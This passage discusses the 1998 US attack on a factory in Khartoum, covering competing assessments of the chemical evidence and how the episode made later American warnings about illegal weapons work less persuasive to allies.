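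An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the attack a mistake caused by inadequate chemical analysis. It cites a 1998 study which accepted that a small amount of a VX ingredient might have passed through or near the factory, but found that the balance of evidence favoured the factory. A contrary view in the New York Review of Books cited later testimony by a witness named al-Fadl as partial support for the claim that al-Qaeda had helped to make chemical weapons in Khartoum. His testimony supports the suspicion that such weapons were made in the city more than it supports the case against this factory.

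The attack also made later American warnings less persuasive. Roberts cites the failure to convince critics about the factory as one reason many allies had come to distrust American evidence of illegal weapons work. Roberts adds that some allies probably found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone.
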